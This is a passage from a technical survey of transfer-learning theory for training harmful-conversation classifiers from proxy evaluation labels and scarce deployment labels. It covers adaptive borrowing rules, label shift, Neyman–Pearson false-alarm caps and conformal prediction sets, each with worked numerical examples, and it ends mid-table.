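They compare this with Gaussian support vector machines fitted exactly to the original labels with nonnegative weights. The weights and tuning may depend on all the data in any way, and a weight of zero deletes an example. Even so, the worst-case excess risk is at least

(1/2) · (1/4)^(n_Q) · (19/20)^(n_P)

This lower bound comes from the event that every label in both samples is wrong. If all the labels are "harmless", the choice of weights doesn't matter, because the fitted score is a sum of positive kernel functions, all with the same sign. The classifier passes everything, even if the developer knows that the proxy is reversed. Adding an intercept doesn't help, because a constant score already fits the labels perfectly.

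Whenever n_Q is at most half of n_P, the ratio of the two risks is at least 0.8 · (19/16)^(n_P/2), which grows exponentially. It follows that no method restricted to such fits can be close to optimal on every class in a collection that includes this one. The risks themselves, however, are usually tiny:

| n_Q | n_P | Reweighting: risk at least | Best method: risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.016 | 2 × 10^(−15) |
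| 5 | 40 | 0.00006 | 2 × 10^(−15) |
| 20 | 40 | 6 × 10^(−14) | 2 × 10^(−15) |
| 500 | 10,000 | 10^(−524) | 10^(−3606) |

At n_Q = 20 and n_P = 40, the proved ratio is about 25, but both bounds are negligible. The theorem implies a noticeable loss only when there are almost no deployment labels.

The lower bound is so small because the family includes methods that nobody would normally call reweighting. Of 40 proxy labels, about two will be correct by chance. A method designed for a reversed proxy could delete the rest and train on those two, which amounts to reversing the labels. It fails only if none of the 40 labels is correct.

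Ordinary reweighting gives one weight to the whole proxy sample, and here the best weight is zero. With 20 deployment labels that are each right 75% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time, which gives an expected excess risk of about 0.0045. Reversing the 40 proxy labels would reduce that risk to almost zero.

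## Choosing from deployment labels whether to borrow

The best way to borrow depends on quantities such as κ, γ, ρ and the tilt τ, which the developer doesn't know. More evaluations would not reveal the tilt. The developer therefore has to use the 500 deployment labels both to train the classifier and to judge how far to trust the 10,000 proxy labels.

### What a hold-out test costs

The obvious method is to set aside some deployment labels, train one classifier with the proxy data and one without, and keep whichever makes fewer errors on the labels set aside. (The cross-validated rule in Chen and Feng's spiral simulation was a version of this.)

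Only the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the developer sets aside 250 labels and the classifiers disagree on 25 of them. If each classifier is right on about half of the 25, chance alone moves the difference between their error rates by about two percentage points, so the comparison will often pick the worse classifier when the true difference is one point.

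More generally, if the classifiers disagree on a share p of the traffic, the noise in comparing them is about √(p/n_Q). Without a limit on p, the noise can be as large as order n_Q^(−1/2), or about 0.045 for 500 labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe give this as the rate for naive cross-validation and note that it can be far from optimal when n_P is large.

A margin condition lowers the error added by this choice to n_Q^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), because a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one then disagrees with it on little of the traffic. With α = 1 and 500 labels, this added error is 0.016. Reeve and colleagues' algorithm incurs it in the last step.

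The table adds 0.016 to several rates from earlier sections, ignoring constants.

| Setting | Deployment labels alone | Borrowing, if known to be right | Borrowing after a hold-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, κ = 0 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Covariate shift, κ = 2 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Nine-number probe, ρ = 1 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Nine-number probe, ρ = 1.5 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
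| Tilted boundary, τ = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.016 |

The loss from testing cancels the modest gain at κ = 2 but leaves more than half of the gain at κ = 0. With the cruder figure of 0.045 for this loss, only the probe with ρ = 1 would still gain. More proxy labels don't reduce either figure for the loss.

In the smooth models, the extra error from using deployment labels to choose whether to borrow is at most of the order of the deployment-only rate, because αβ ≤ d. But with a tilted boundary, it is eight times the deployment-only rate, because all 500 labels help to estimate the direction of a flat boundary, while counting errors uses only the labels from the few conversations on which two nearby boundaries disagree.

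### Minimising proxy error under a deployment constraint

For a fixed family of classifiers, Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this price by not setting any labels aside. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the classifier in the family with the fewest errors on the deployment labels (the deployment fit).
2. Keep every classifier whose error rate on those labels exceeds that of the deployment fit by at most c√(p·a) + c·a. Here p is the share of deployment conversations on which the two disagree, c is a constant, and a is about (d_H log(n_Q/d_H) + log(1/δ))/n_Q, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.
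3. Among the classifiers kept, choose the one with the fewest errors on the proxy labels.

So the algorithm minimises proxy error over the classifiers that meet a constraint set using the deployment sample. Every classifier that meets the constraint has a deployment excess risk of at most order (d_H/n_Q)^(1/(2−ν_Q)), the deployment-only rate. If P and Q share a best classifier, that classifier also meets the constraint with high probability, since only sampling noise can make it look worse than the deployment fit. Minimising proxy error over a set that contains it gives the usual proxy rate, which ρ converts into a deployment rate. The chosen classifier satisfies both bounds, so its deployment excess risk is at most the smaller of the two rates, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs neither ρ nor the noise exponents as inputs.

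If the best classifiers differ, ρ is infinite and only the deployment bound remains. For that case, Hanneke and Kpotufe offer a simpler rule, which trains on the proxy labels alone, uses the resulting classifier if it meets the constraint in step 2, and otherwise uses the deployment fit. Up to constants and logarithms, the chosen classifier's excess risk is either the deployment-only rate or the sum of the proxy rate and the penalty for borrowing, whichever is smaller.

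A hold-out test treats the two candidates equally, so noise in the test can make it reject a good proxy classifier. This rule keeps the proxy classifier unless the deployment labels give clear evidence against it. If the rule keeps a bad one, the added error is at most of the same order as the error of the deployment fit.

With 500 labels, though, "clearly" is a strict standard. For the nine-number probe at 95% confidence, a is about 0.084. If c = 1 (the paper leaves it unspecified), any classifier that disagrees with the deployment fit on fewer than about 110 of the 500 conversations passes automatically, because its error rate can't exceed the deployment fit's by more than the constraint allows. Even with noise-free labels, the rule would reject a proxy classifier that misclassifies a third of the traffic, but not one that misclassifies a fifth.

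Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe the reverse algorithm, which is the form their introduction summarises. It minimises deployment error among classifiers that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy data. A developer can discard the evaluations after finding this permitted set, but the guarantee requires the same classifier to be best on both proxy and deployment data. In the earlier example with noise-free thresholds, the evaluators' boundary was at 0.3 and the reviewers' at 0.5. If evaluation scores are also uniform and c = 1, the reverse algorithm keeps only thresholds within about 0.003 of 0.3 and is wrong on 20% of the traffic, while the main algorithm chooses a threshold of about 0.45 and is wrong on 5%. Deployment labels alone would give an error of the order of 0.2%, so the main algorithm's protection holds only up to constant and logarithmic factors.

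Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is also computationally hard in general, and Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical.

### Using the proxy only near the boundary

A developer may trust the deployment labels on some conversations and not on others. *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, by Jianqing Fan, Cheng Gao and Jason Klusowski, builds a classifier on this idea, which they call Transfer Around Boundary:

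1. Estimate η_Q from the deployment labels, for example by averaging the labels of nearest neighbours.
2. Train a separate classifier on the proxy labels.
3. For each conversation, follow the deployment estimate if it is at least some cutoff away from 1/2. Otherwise follow the proxy classifier.

In an earlier example, 52 of 58 deployment neighbours were harmful, but 1,158 proxy neighbours outvoted them, so Cai and Wei's adaptive vote did not flag the conversation. The new method flags it whatever the proxy labels are, because the deployment estimate of 0.90 is far from 1/2.

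The guarantee depends on what the paper calls the ambiguity level. To calculate it, take the traffic whose deployment signal |η_Q − 1/2| is below a given size and where the proxy signal is on the wrong side or too weak, then add up the deployment signal there. The excess risk is at most of the order of the smaller of two quantities:

- the error from learning the proxy where its signal is strong, plus the ambiguity level at twice the cutoff
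- the cutoff raised to the power 1 + α

A proxy can therefore be wrong about any number of clear-cut conversations with almost no effect on the classifier's error, if the deployment labels are dense enough to show that those conversations are clear-cut. Mistakes on doubtful conversations do increase the error, but each one increases it only slightly.

If η_P and η_Q differ by at most Δ everywhere, the minimax rate is, up to logarithms, the smaller of the deployment-only rate and

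n_P^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + Δ^(1+α)

In the running example with Δ = 0.05, the sum is about 0.013, compared with 0.045 for deployment labels alone. The sum has no extra term for holding out labels, because the method never has to choose one classifier for all the traffic.

The theoretical cutoff can be too large to use at realistic sample sizes. It is of order log(max(n_P, n_Q))/√k, where k is the number of deployment neighbours. With k = 22 and 10,000 proxy labels, this is about 2 if the constant is 1. No estimate can be more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so none would reach the cutoff, and the method would follow the proxy on every conversation. The formal protection against a bad proxy also disappears, because the deployment-only rate gains a factor of log²(10,000), or about 85.

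Fan and colleagues suggest a practical cutoff between 0.5/√n_Q and 1/√n_Q, which is 0.022 to 0.045 for 500 labels. With 22 neighbours, the method would then consult the proxy only when the labels split 11 to 11. A developer could instead choose the cutoff that gives the fewest errors on deployment labels, but whether this preserves the optimal rate is an open question. (Lepski's method is another possibility that they mention.)

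They tested the method on a square with η_Q between 0.4 and 0.6, using 200 deployment labels, 1,000 proxy labels and a cutoff of 0.05. When the proxy was reliable, the method was about as accurate as training on proxy data alone. When they weakened the proxy or reversed its labels over larger regions, the method did much better than proxy-only training, merged data and Cai and Wei's weighted vote, and its accuracy stayed close to that of deployment-only training. In further simulations with logistic models, it also kept some accuracy at large angles between the two boundaries, where proxy-only and merged training did worse than deployment-only training.

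The logistic theory gives a more favourable picture of tilted boundaries than Chen and Feng's low-dimensional model. If only k₀ of d inputs matter in deployment and the angle between the boundaries is at most θ radians, the minimax rate is the smaller of k₀ log d/n_Q and

k₀ log d/n_P + θ²

again up to logarithms in the sample sizes. Suppose 10 of 4,096 activations matter and θ = 0.1. The deployment-only rate is then 0.17, and the rate with borrowing is 0.018. In Chen and Feng's model, a tilt of this size limits the proxy labels to the worth of 100 deployment labels. Here the ceiling is about 8,300, because finding the right activations takes many labels and the tilt costs no more than before.

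### Checking a proxy-assisted fit against deployment labels

Chen and Feng designed a selector for their tilted-boundary model, where counting errors on held-out labels is too crude. It splits the deployment sample into four blocks and the proxy sample into two, then works as follows:

1. Use one block from each sample to estimate the aligned strength s. If s is not clearly positive, use the fallback in step 3.
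2. Train a support vector machine on a second block from each sample, setting the ratio of proxy weight to deployment weight, u/(1 − u), to about s·n_P/n_Q.
3. Train a fallback on a third deployment block alone.
4. Use the last deployment block to estimate the direction of the deployment boundary. The estimate averages the inputs after reversing the sign of the harmless ones.
5. Draw a band around this estimated boundary, with a width of order √(log(n_P + n_Q)/n_Q). Accept the classifier from step 2 if it agrees with the estimated boundary everywhere outside the band, by a small margin. Otherwise use the fallback.

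Inside the band, the classifier cannot determine the right decision from the deployment labels, so it may follow the proxy there. As in the wedge between two tilted boundaries, mistakes in the band add only a small total excess error, of the order of the band's width squared, which is log(n_P + n_Q)/n_Q.

The weight in step 2 doesn't depend on the tilt. At s = 1, it is the same as proportional pooling, which is far too much weight for a tilt of 0.1. Chen and Feng prove that the selector doesn't need the ideal weight, because whenever this simple choice does badly, the fallback is close to optimal. When the proxy is informative, the check rarely rejects the classifier, and the fallback's larger error counts only in proportion to the chance of rejection.

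The selector has two guarantees. On the tilted-boundary class, it achieves the minimax rate without knowing s or τ, up to a factor of log(n_P + n_Q), which disappears when τ = 0. The second is a safety guarantee that, for any proxy distribution, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times log(n_P + n_Q)/n_Q.

"Any proxy" covers arbitrary inputs from the same ball and arbitrary labels, including reversed ones. But the proxy sample must be independent of the deployment sample, and it may not be if evaluators write their prompts after reading the labelled traffic. The guarantee also assumes that deployment traffic is spread evenly over the ball, that the boundary is flat and passes through the centre, and that the label margin grows in proportion to distance from the boundary, apart from a factor that depends only on distance from the centre.

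The logarithm also matters, because it is about 10 with the developer's samples. Ignoring constants, this makes the selector's safety bound about 0.021, compared with 0.002 for deployment labels alone and 0.016 for a hold-out test. The selector's bound is better than the hold-out test's only above roughly 1,100 deployment labels. It is an open question whether any method can avoid the logarithm.

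The exact acceptance rule in Chen and Feng's supplement is stricter still, because it rejects the proxy-assisted classifier whenever the direction estimate is too noisy. In two dimensions, passing this test takes roughly 200,000 deployment labels in the fourth block, even if an unspecified constant in the rule is only 1. A developer with 500 labels would always get the fallback. Step 5 also compares the classifiers on a grid with spacing (n_P + n_Q)^(−3), or about 10^24 points in two dimensions, and Chen and Feng have no efficient implementation. The selector proves that near-optimal adaptation is possible in this model, but it can't be run in practice as written.

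### When the choice is too large for the data

All the adaptive results above take the family of classifiers, or the smoothness model, as given. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* considers a developer who must also choose among nested families, such as probes that read more and more activations. Each family has its own transfer exponent and additive error from borrowing. For two-layer threshold networks, the paper constructs distributions where widening the network raises the exponent but lowers the additive error.

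Suppose the choice is between thresholds and intervals on a score, with no noise condition. A threshold is best for the traffic, and thresholds transfer with ρ = 1. The evaluations include some harmless examples with very high scores that never occur in the traffic, so an interval fits the evaluations better, but intervals transfer with ρ = 3. Ignoring constants, the 10,000 proxy labels give a rate of 0.01 with thresholds and 0.24 with intervals, while the deployment labels alone give 0.045.

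A developer who knew that thresholds transfer better would achieve 0.01. The paper's adaptive method guarantees only the smaller of 0.24 and 0.045, because its proxy rate is the one for the smallest family that contains the best proxy classifier. The paper proves that no method can improve on this guarantee in general without knowing the transfer exponents, even if it is allowed to return a classifier from outside all the families. The gap between the two rates can be arbitrarily large.

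This is consistent with Hanneke and Kpotufe's result for a fixed family, where the learner only has to do as well as the better of two samples and can use the deployment labels to rule out a proxy classifier that is much worse than the deployment fit. Choosing between families requires knowing which one transfers faster. Proxy labels only show which family fits the proxy best, and there may be too few deployment labels to supply the missing information. The adaptive method still does no worse than using deployment labels alone, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the developer only loses a possible gain.

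A similar problem arises with many proxy sources. Hanneke and Kpotufe's *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) concerns a learner with many small datasets that all share the same best classifier. Hanneke and Xu's *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) explains that the proof mixes good sources with a much larger number of noisy ones. Good sources always give the correct label for the one hard input. Noisy sources seldom include that input and label it almost at random when they do, but there are so many of them that those that look good by chance far outnumber the good ones. A learner who knows how the sources rank can use the good ones, but without the ranking, no better rate can be guaranteed than from deployment labels alone.

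The original proof requires very few labels per source and a very large number of sources. When ν = 1/2, it allows at most two labels per source, and hiding 10,000 good sources with one label each takes about 6 × 10^18 noisy ones. Hanneke and Xu remove the limit on labels per source, so larger datasets alone do not solve the problem, but the number of sources must still grow exponentially with the size of each dataset. A developer with one evaluation set, or ten sets of 1,000 labels, has far too few sources for these results to apply. With one proxy, the developer only has to decide whether to trust it, and a wrong decision does little harm if the method compares the result with the deployment fit.

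### When the developer knows how the sources are ordered

Hanneke and Xu conclude that a learner with very many sources needs information beyond the samples, such as which sources are closest to deployment. The regression model in *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* includes such information. Each domain has a known identifier, for example the date its data were collected, and the regression coefficients change smoothly with that identifier.

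The estimator first pools the domains to get a pilot estimate of the deployment coefficients, giving more weight to domains whose identifiers are close to that of deployment. It then fits the coefficients to the deployment data with a penalty for moving away from the pilot. The penalty is based on inverse-variance weighting, so the final estimate stays closer to a more precise pilot. Suppose there is a single coefficient and the deployment estimate has an expected squared error of 0.002. Inverse-variance weighting would put 91% of the weight on an independent pilot with an error of 0.0002, but only 9% on one with an error of 0.02. The combined error would be about 0.00018 in the first case and 0.0018 in the second, so even the poor pilot would slightly improve on the deployment estimate.

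The estimator's squared error achieves the minimax rate up to constants, with no logarithmic factor, and this rate is never worse than the deployment-only rate of 1/n_Q. Suppose the 10,000 proxy labels come from 12 evaluation sets with dates spread over a range of length 1. If the coefficients have smoothness 2, the rate is about 0.0006, compared with 0.002 from deployment labels alone. If they have smoothness 1, 12 sets are too few to help, and the rate stays at 0.002.

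The method also provides confidence intervals for the coefficients, which a developer could use to check whether a feature still predicts harm. Its protection depends on the regression model being right for the deployment data, and it applies to squared error in the coefficients. Small coefficient errors usually mean few wrong decisions, but the theorem does not give a rate for classification.

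## Rare harms and unequal costs of error

The methods for deciding whether to borrow use error rate to measure a classifier's performance, as do nearly all the rates they rely on, including Chen and Feng's. Error rate is a poor measure for safety work because harmful conversations are rare. If, for illustration, 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that passes everything has an error rate of 0.001, so its excess risk is at most 0.001. That is a tenth of the best rate in the running example with 10,000 proxy labels under covariate shift (0.010), even though the classifier misses every harmful conversation.

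Evaluation sets often contain about as many harmful conversations as harmless ones, because developers want enough examples of both. A random sample of 500 conversations from the traffic would have a 61% chance of containing no harmful ones. The two kinds of error also differ in severity, since a missed request for help with a weapon may do far more damage than a false alarm that a reviewer clears in a minute.

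### Correcting for the base rate

Under label shift, the evaluations and the traffic differ only in their shares of harmful and harmless conversations. If π_P and π_Q are the harmful shares of the evaluations and the traffic, Bayes' rule gives

η_Q/(1 − η_Q) = η_P/(1 − η_P) × [π_Q/(1 − π_Q)] / [π_P/(1 − π_P)]

With π_P = 0.5 and π_Q = 0.001, the correction divides the odds of harm by 999. A conversation with η_P = 0.9 therefore has η_Q of about 0.009, and η_Q reaches 1/2 only when η_P reaches 0.999. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 6.9 for every conversation, the simplest case of the linear adjustment described earlier.

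Whether the correction is right depends on how the evaluators built their set. If they set out to write 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations, label shift is a reasonable first description. If they sampled real conversations on risky topics and found that half were harmful, covariate shift describes the data better. η_P and η_Q may then be equal, in which case the correction would turn a correct probability of 0.5 into 0.001.

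Unequal costs move the threshold in the other direction. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost is then 99η_Q for passing a conversation and 1 − η_Q for flagging it, so the developer should flag it when η_Q is above 0.01. Under label shift, the matching odds on the evaluations are 999/99, or about 10 to 1, which puts the proxy threshold at about 0.91. A developer who leaves it at 1/2 in effect treats a miss as 999 times as costly as a false alarm.

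Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, it catches 900 and raises 9,990 false alarms. It makes about ten times as many errors as a classifier that flags nothing, but if a missed harmful conversation counts 99 times as much as a false alarm (a cost ratio of 99), its total weighted error is about a fifth as large.

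### Why agreement at 1/2 is not enough

When harm is rare, η_Q is far below 1/2 for almost all traffic. Cai and Wei's assumptions then require little more than η_P also being below 1/2 by some margin.

If two conversations have η_Q = 0.005 and η_Q = 0.05, the developer should pass the first and flag the second at a threshold of 0.01. But the evaluations could give them η_P = 0.30 and η_P = 0.10. These values satisfy Cai and Wei's signal condition with γ = 1 and C_γ = 0.4, but they rank the two conversations in the wrong order. No cutoff on η_P classifies both correctly, and more proxy labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order. Reeve and colleagues' transfer functions allow the same reversal, because their slope condition compares each value only with the value at 1/2.

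The earlier theory can still apply if the developer counts each harmful label 99 times. This changes a probability η to 99η/(99η + 1 − η), which equals 1/2 when η = 0.01. But all the assumptions must then hold for the reweighted probabilities. In particular, the margin condition must limit the traffic near η_Q = 0.01, where there can be much more traffic than near 1/2. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, at most 0.2% can have η_Q of 1/2 or more, but up to 10% can have η_Q of 0.01 or more.

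### Minimax rates under label shift

Label shift with these shares fits Reeve and colleagues' model, but the slope φ is only 0.002, so 10,000 proxy labels count as φ²n_P = 0.04 labels in their rate. The model is too general here because it doesn't use the fact that a single number describes the whole shift.

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem*, do use it. They assume that the densities of harmful and harmless conversations both have smoothness β, and keep the margin and strong density assumptions. The minimax rate is then

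max{(n_P + n_Q)^(−2β/(2β+d)), 1/n_Q}^((1+α)/2)

The first term is the error from estimating the two densities, which are the same in both samples, so every label reduces it. The second is the error from estimating π_Q, which only deployment data can reduce. With β = α = 1 and d = 2, the developer's two samples give a rate of 0.010, compared with 0.045 for the deployment labels alone. A proxy label helps as much as a deployment label until n_P reaches about n_Q^(1+d/(2β)), or 250,000. Beyond that, the error in π_Q dominates and the rate stays at 0.002.

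The developer may not need deployment labels. If the traffic is unlabelled, n_Q counts unlabelled conversations. The rate is then the same except that n_P replaces n_P + n_Q in the first term. With 10,000 proxy labels, about 100 unlabelled conversations are enough to reach 0.010, ignoring constants. Under covariate shift, by contrast, unlabelled traffic could not improve the rate.

Maity, Sun and Banerjee prove that a method called distribution matching achieves the unlabelled rate. It starts with any pilot classifier that does better than chance. Suppose the pilot flags a share a of harmful evaluations and a share b of harmless ones. Under label shift, it has the same two rates on the traffic, so if it flags a share f of the traffic,

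π_Q = (f − b)/(a − b)

The developer then reweights the proxy labels to match this estimate.

For the classifier above, a = 0.9, b = 0.01 and f = 0.01089, which gives π_Q = 0.001. But the developer has to estimate b from 5,000 harmless evaluations, with a standard error of 0.0014. The resulting standard error in the estimate of π_Q is about 0.0016, which is larger than π_Q, and more traffic doesn't reduce it. The estimate would be negative about one time in four.

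*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) computes confidence regions for the class weights and, like earlier work, replaces negative weights with zero. A weight of zero on harmful conversations would lead the developer to flag nothing. The paper's solver never failed numerically in tests with nearly absent classes, but that doesn't make the estimate of a rare class's share precise.

The minimax theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each class makes up at least a fixed share of each population, and its constants can depend on that minimum share. In Maity, Sun and Banerjee's simulations, one class makes up 50% of the proxy data and 90% of the deployment data.

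The main alternative to matching is expectation–maximisation. It starts with a guess for π_Q, uses the guess to convert η_P into η_Q, averages η_Q over the traffic to get a new guess, and repeats. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that earlier studies found expectation–maximisation clearly more accurate than matching when the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Zhang's own method did better still on two image benchmarks. But a small error in the probabilities of harmless conversations can still outweigh the 0.1% of the developer's traffic that is harmful.

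### Capping false alarms

Developers often find it easier to say how many false alarms their reviewers can handle than to decide how heavily to weigh a miss. Neyman–Pearson classification caps the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags) and minimises the miss rate (the share of harmful conversations that it passes). Neither rate depends on how common harm is, so under pure label shift the best classifier for a given cap is the same on the evaluations and the traffic.

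Learning that classifier usually requires harmful examples. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, derive the rates for a single population whose distribution of harmless examples is known. For most families of classifiers, the excess miss rate is of order √(d_H/n), where d_H is the VC dimension and n counts only harmful examples. The exceptions are families with a very simple structure, such as thresholds on a single score, for which the rate is at most d_H/n and is zero when one permitted threshold flags everything the others flag.

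This exception is useful in practice. Once the developer has fixed a score, the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the cap, and finding it takes no harmful examples and almost no labels. For example, if 0.1% of traffic is harmful and a threshold flags 1% of all traffic, the false-alarm rate must be between 0.90% and 1.001%. The developer still needs harmful examples to learn the score and to measure how many harms the threshold misses.

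### Transfer from imperfect harmful examples

*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) studies how to learn from harmful examples that differ from those in deployment. It assumes that harmless conversations have the same distribution in the proxy and deployment data.

Harmful evaluations and harmful traffic can look very different and still lead to the same classifier. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for harmless conversations, 1 for harmful traffic and 3 for harmful evaluations, which are more blatant. If at most 1% of harmless conversations may be flagged, the best rule for both traffic and evaluations is to flag scores above 2.33. If the goal were instead to minimise the overall error rate with equal class shares, the best thresholds would be 0.5 for traffic and 1.5 for evaluations. The 2.33 threshold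 misses 25% of the harmful evaluations but 91% of the harmful traffic, so the miss rate on evaluations can be a very misleading estimate of the miss rate on traffic, even when training on evaluations produces the right rule. If the harmful evaluations also had a different standard deviation, the best rules would generally differ.

Kalan and Kpotufe adapt Hanneke and Kpotufe's risk transfer exponent ρ to this problem. It now bounds the excess miss rate on the traffic by a power of the excess miss rate on the evaluations, among classifiers that roughly meet the cap. Let m_P and m_Q be the numbers of harmful examples in the two samples. For d_H of at least 3 and a cap below 1/2, no method can guarantee an excess miss rate below a constant times the smaller of

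penalty + (d_H/m_P)^(1/(2ρ)) and (d_H/m_Q)^(1/2)

The penalty is the excess miss rate, measured on the traffic, of the classifier that is best for the evaluations. It is zero in the example with normal scores.

The table applies this to the nine-number probe from earlier (d_H = 10), with 5,000 harmful evaluations, no penalty and constants ignored. The last column assumes the developer finds harmful conversations by labelling random traffic.

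| ρ | Excess miss rate from the evaluations | Harmful deployment examples for the same rate | Random conversations to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 224 | 224,000 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 79 | 79,000 |

Even poorly matched harmful evaluations are therefore worth a great deal of random labelling, though at ρ = 3 the guarantee itself is poor.

An adaptive rule matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It trains one classifier on the harmful proxy examples and another on the harmful deployment examples, both subject to the cap. It keeps the proxy-trained classifier unless that classifier misses clearly more of the harmful deployment examples than the other does. This check is very weak when there are few such examples. With 20 of them, 95% confidence, and the unspecified constant taken as 1, the rule would reject the proxy-trained classifier only if its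 miss rate were about 70 percentage points higher.

*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) turns the theory into an algorithm that can train neural networks. Like Hanneke and Kpotufe's main algorithm, it minimises proxy errors under a constraint set by the deployment data. It also applies the cap as a second constraint. The error bound has the same form as before.

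### When harmless conversations differ too

Evaluators often fill the harmless half of a dataset with hard negatives, which look more dangerous than ordinary traffic. In the example with normal scores, suppose harmless evaluations are centred at 0.5 and harmless traffic at 0. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless evaluations flags only 0.23% of the harmless traffic and misses 97% of the harmful traffic. If the harmless evaluations are instead small talk centred at −0.5, a threshold set the same way flags 3.4% of the harmless traffic, more than three times the 1% cap.

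Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, allow both classes to change. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep the classifiers that meet the cap on the harmless deployment examples, with some allowance for noise, and whose miss rate on the harmful ones is close to the best.
2. Find the lowest cap on proxy false alarms, no lower than the original cap, that at least one of these classifiers meets. Discard those that don't meet it.
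3. Among the rest, choose a classifier that is close to the best on harmful examples from both samples. If there is none, choose the best on the harmful deployment examples.

Step 2 translates the deployment cap into a proxy cap, so the developer doesn't need to know how harmless evaluations relate to harmless traffic. Up to constants, the guarantees for both error rates are never worse than those from deployment data alone, and they improve when the proxy is informative.

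The theorem requires many harmless deployment examples, though these are easy to find in traffic. The allowance for noise, which is of order 1/√n, must be at most 7/16 of the cap. Even if the constant in that allowance were only 1, this would require about 520 harmless examples for a cap of 10% and about 52,000 for a cap of 1%.

Kalan and colleagues tested the method on two climate datasets, where the rare class was heavy rain and the two populations were different locations. They used 40 deployment examples and 50 to 950 proxy examples of each class, with a cap of 10%. When the proxy location was informative, the method stayed close to the cap, while deployment-only training exceeded it by more and missed more heavy rain. When the proxy was uninformative, the two did about equally well. With only 40 deployment examples per class, these tests don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the results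 are encouraging but don't confirm the bound.

### Conformal classifiers

A conformal classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. Here the set could be "harmful", "harmless" or both, and the developer could send conversations that get both labels to a reviewer. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label.

Average coverage means little when harm is rare. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, always answering "harmless" achieves 99.9% coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population and reaches 90% coverage while failing on everyone else. A safety classifier needs class-specific coverage, such as prediction sets that include "harmful" for at least 90% of harmful conversations.

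*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) gives such a guarantee when inputs and label probabilities both change. It assumes that η_P is an increasing function of η_Q, so the evaluations rank conversations correctly. Label shift satisfies this assumption. For a single threshold, whatever its value, the function only has to keep conversations on the correct side of it.

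Their method estimates η_P from half the proxy data, then sets a threshold for each class using the remaining proxy examples and the deployment examples of that class. The weights depend on a density ratio, which for the harmful class measures how common an input is in harmful traffic relative to harmful evaluations. The coverage result requires this ratio to be known and every kind of harmful traffic to have some chance of appearing in the harmful evaluations. Coverage holds even if the estimate of η_P is poor or the ranking is wrong, but the sets may then be large, with both labels returned for most conversations.

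In simulations with three classes and a coverage target of 90%, the method's average coverage was 93.2% with the true ratios and 90.3% with estimated ones. Conformal prediction with deployment labels alone reached 88.5%, and an earlier weighted method that ignores deployment labels reached 81.1% with estimated ratios. But the simulations had about 100 deployment labels per class. A developer with one or two harmful conversations from real traffic has almost no data for estimating that class's ratio. Under pure label shift, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the developer can calibrate each class on the evaluations without weights.

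Without an assumption that links the two populations, no amount of proxy data and unlabelled traffic can replace deployment labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing two deployment distributions that differ only in their unseen labels. Suppose users start writing in a new slang to which the classifier gives low harm scores. Unlabelled traffic shows how common the slang is, but not whether the conversations that use it are harmful. A method that protects against both possibilities must include "harmful" in the prediction sets for many of these conversations, which is unnecessary if the slang is innocent.

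Han and colleagues therefore set each class's threshold from deployment labels alone. With two classes and 95% confidence, a useful threshold requires at least 42 examples of each class for 90% coverage and 437 for 99%. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, finding enough harmful examples would require labeling about 42,000 random conversations for 90% coverage and 437,000 for 99%. With fewer harmful examples, the method keeps its guarantee by including "harmful" in every set, so it can't clear any conversation automatically. The guarantee also covers harmful conversations only as a group, so at 90% coverage the classifier could clear every veiled threat if veiled threats made up less than a tenth of the harmful traffic.

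## How many deployment labels to buy and how long they stay useful

The calculations so far used a fixed 10,000 proxy labels and 500 deployment labels. A developer can usually buy more of either, and can use the rates to help decide how to divide the money. The rates also assume that the traffic stays the same after launch. When it changes, deployment labels go out of date.

### Dividing a budget between the two samples

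Under covariate shift and under Cai and Wei's assumptions, the effective sample size has the form n_P^a + n_Q, where the power a depends on κ or γ. One more deployment label adds 1 to this sum, and one more proxy label adds a · n_P^(a−1). If a deployment label costs 50 times as much as a proxy label, the last label of each kind gives equal value for money when

50 · a · n_P^(a−1) = 1, or n_P = (50a)^(1/(1−a))

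In Chen and Feng's tilted-boundary model, n_P proxy labels are worth n_P s²/(1 + n_P τ²) deployment labels. An additional proxy label is worth 1/50 of a deployment label when n_P = (s√50 − 1)/τ².

| Relation | Proxy labels to buy | Worth in deployment labels | Price in deployment labels | Value of the 10,001st proxy label per unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
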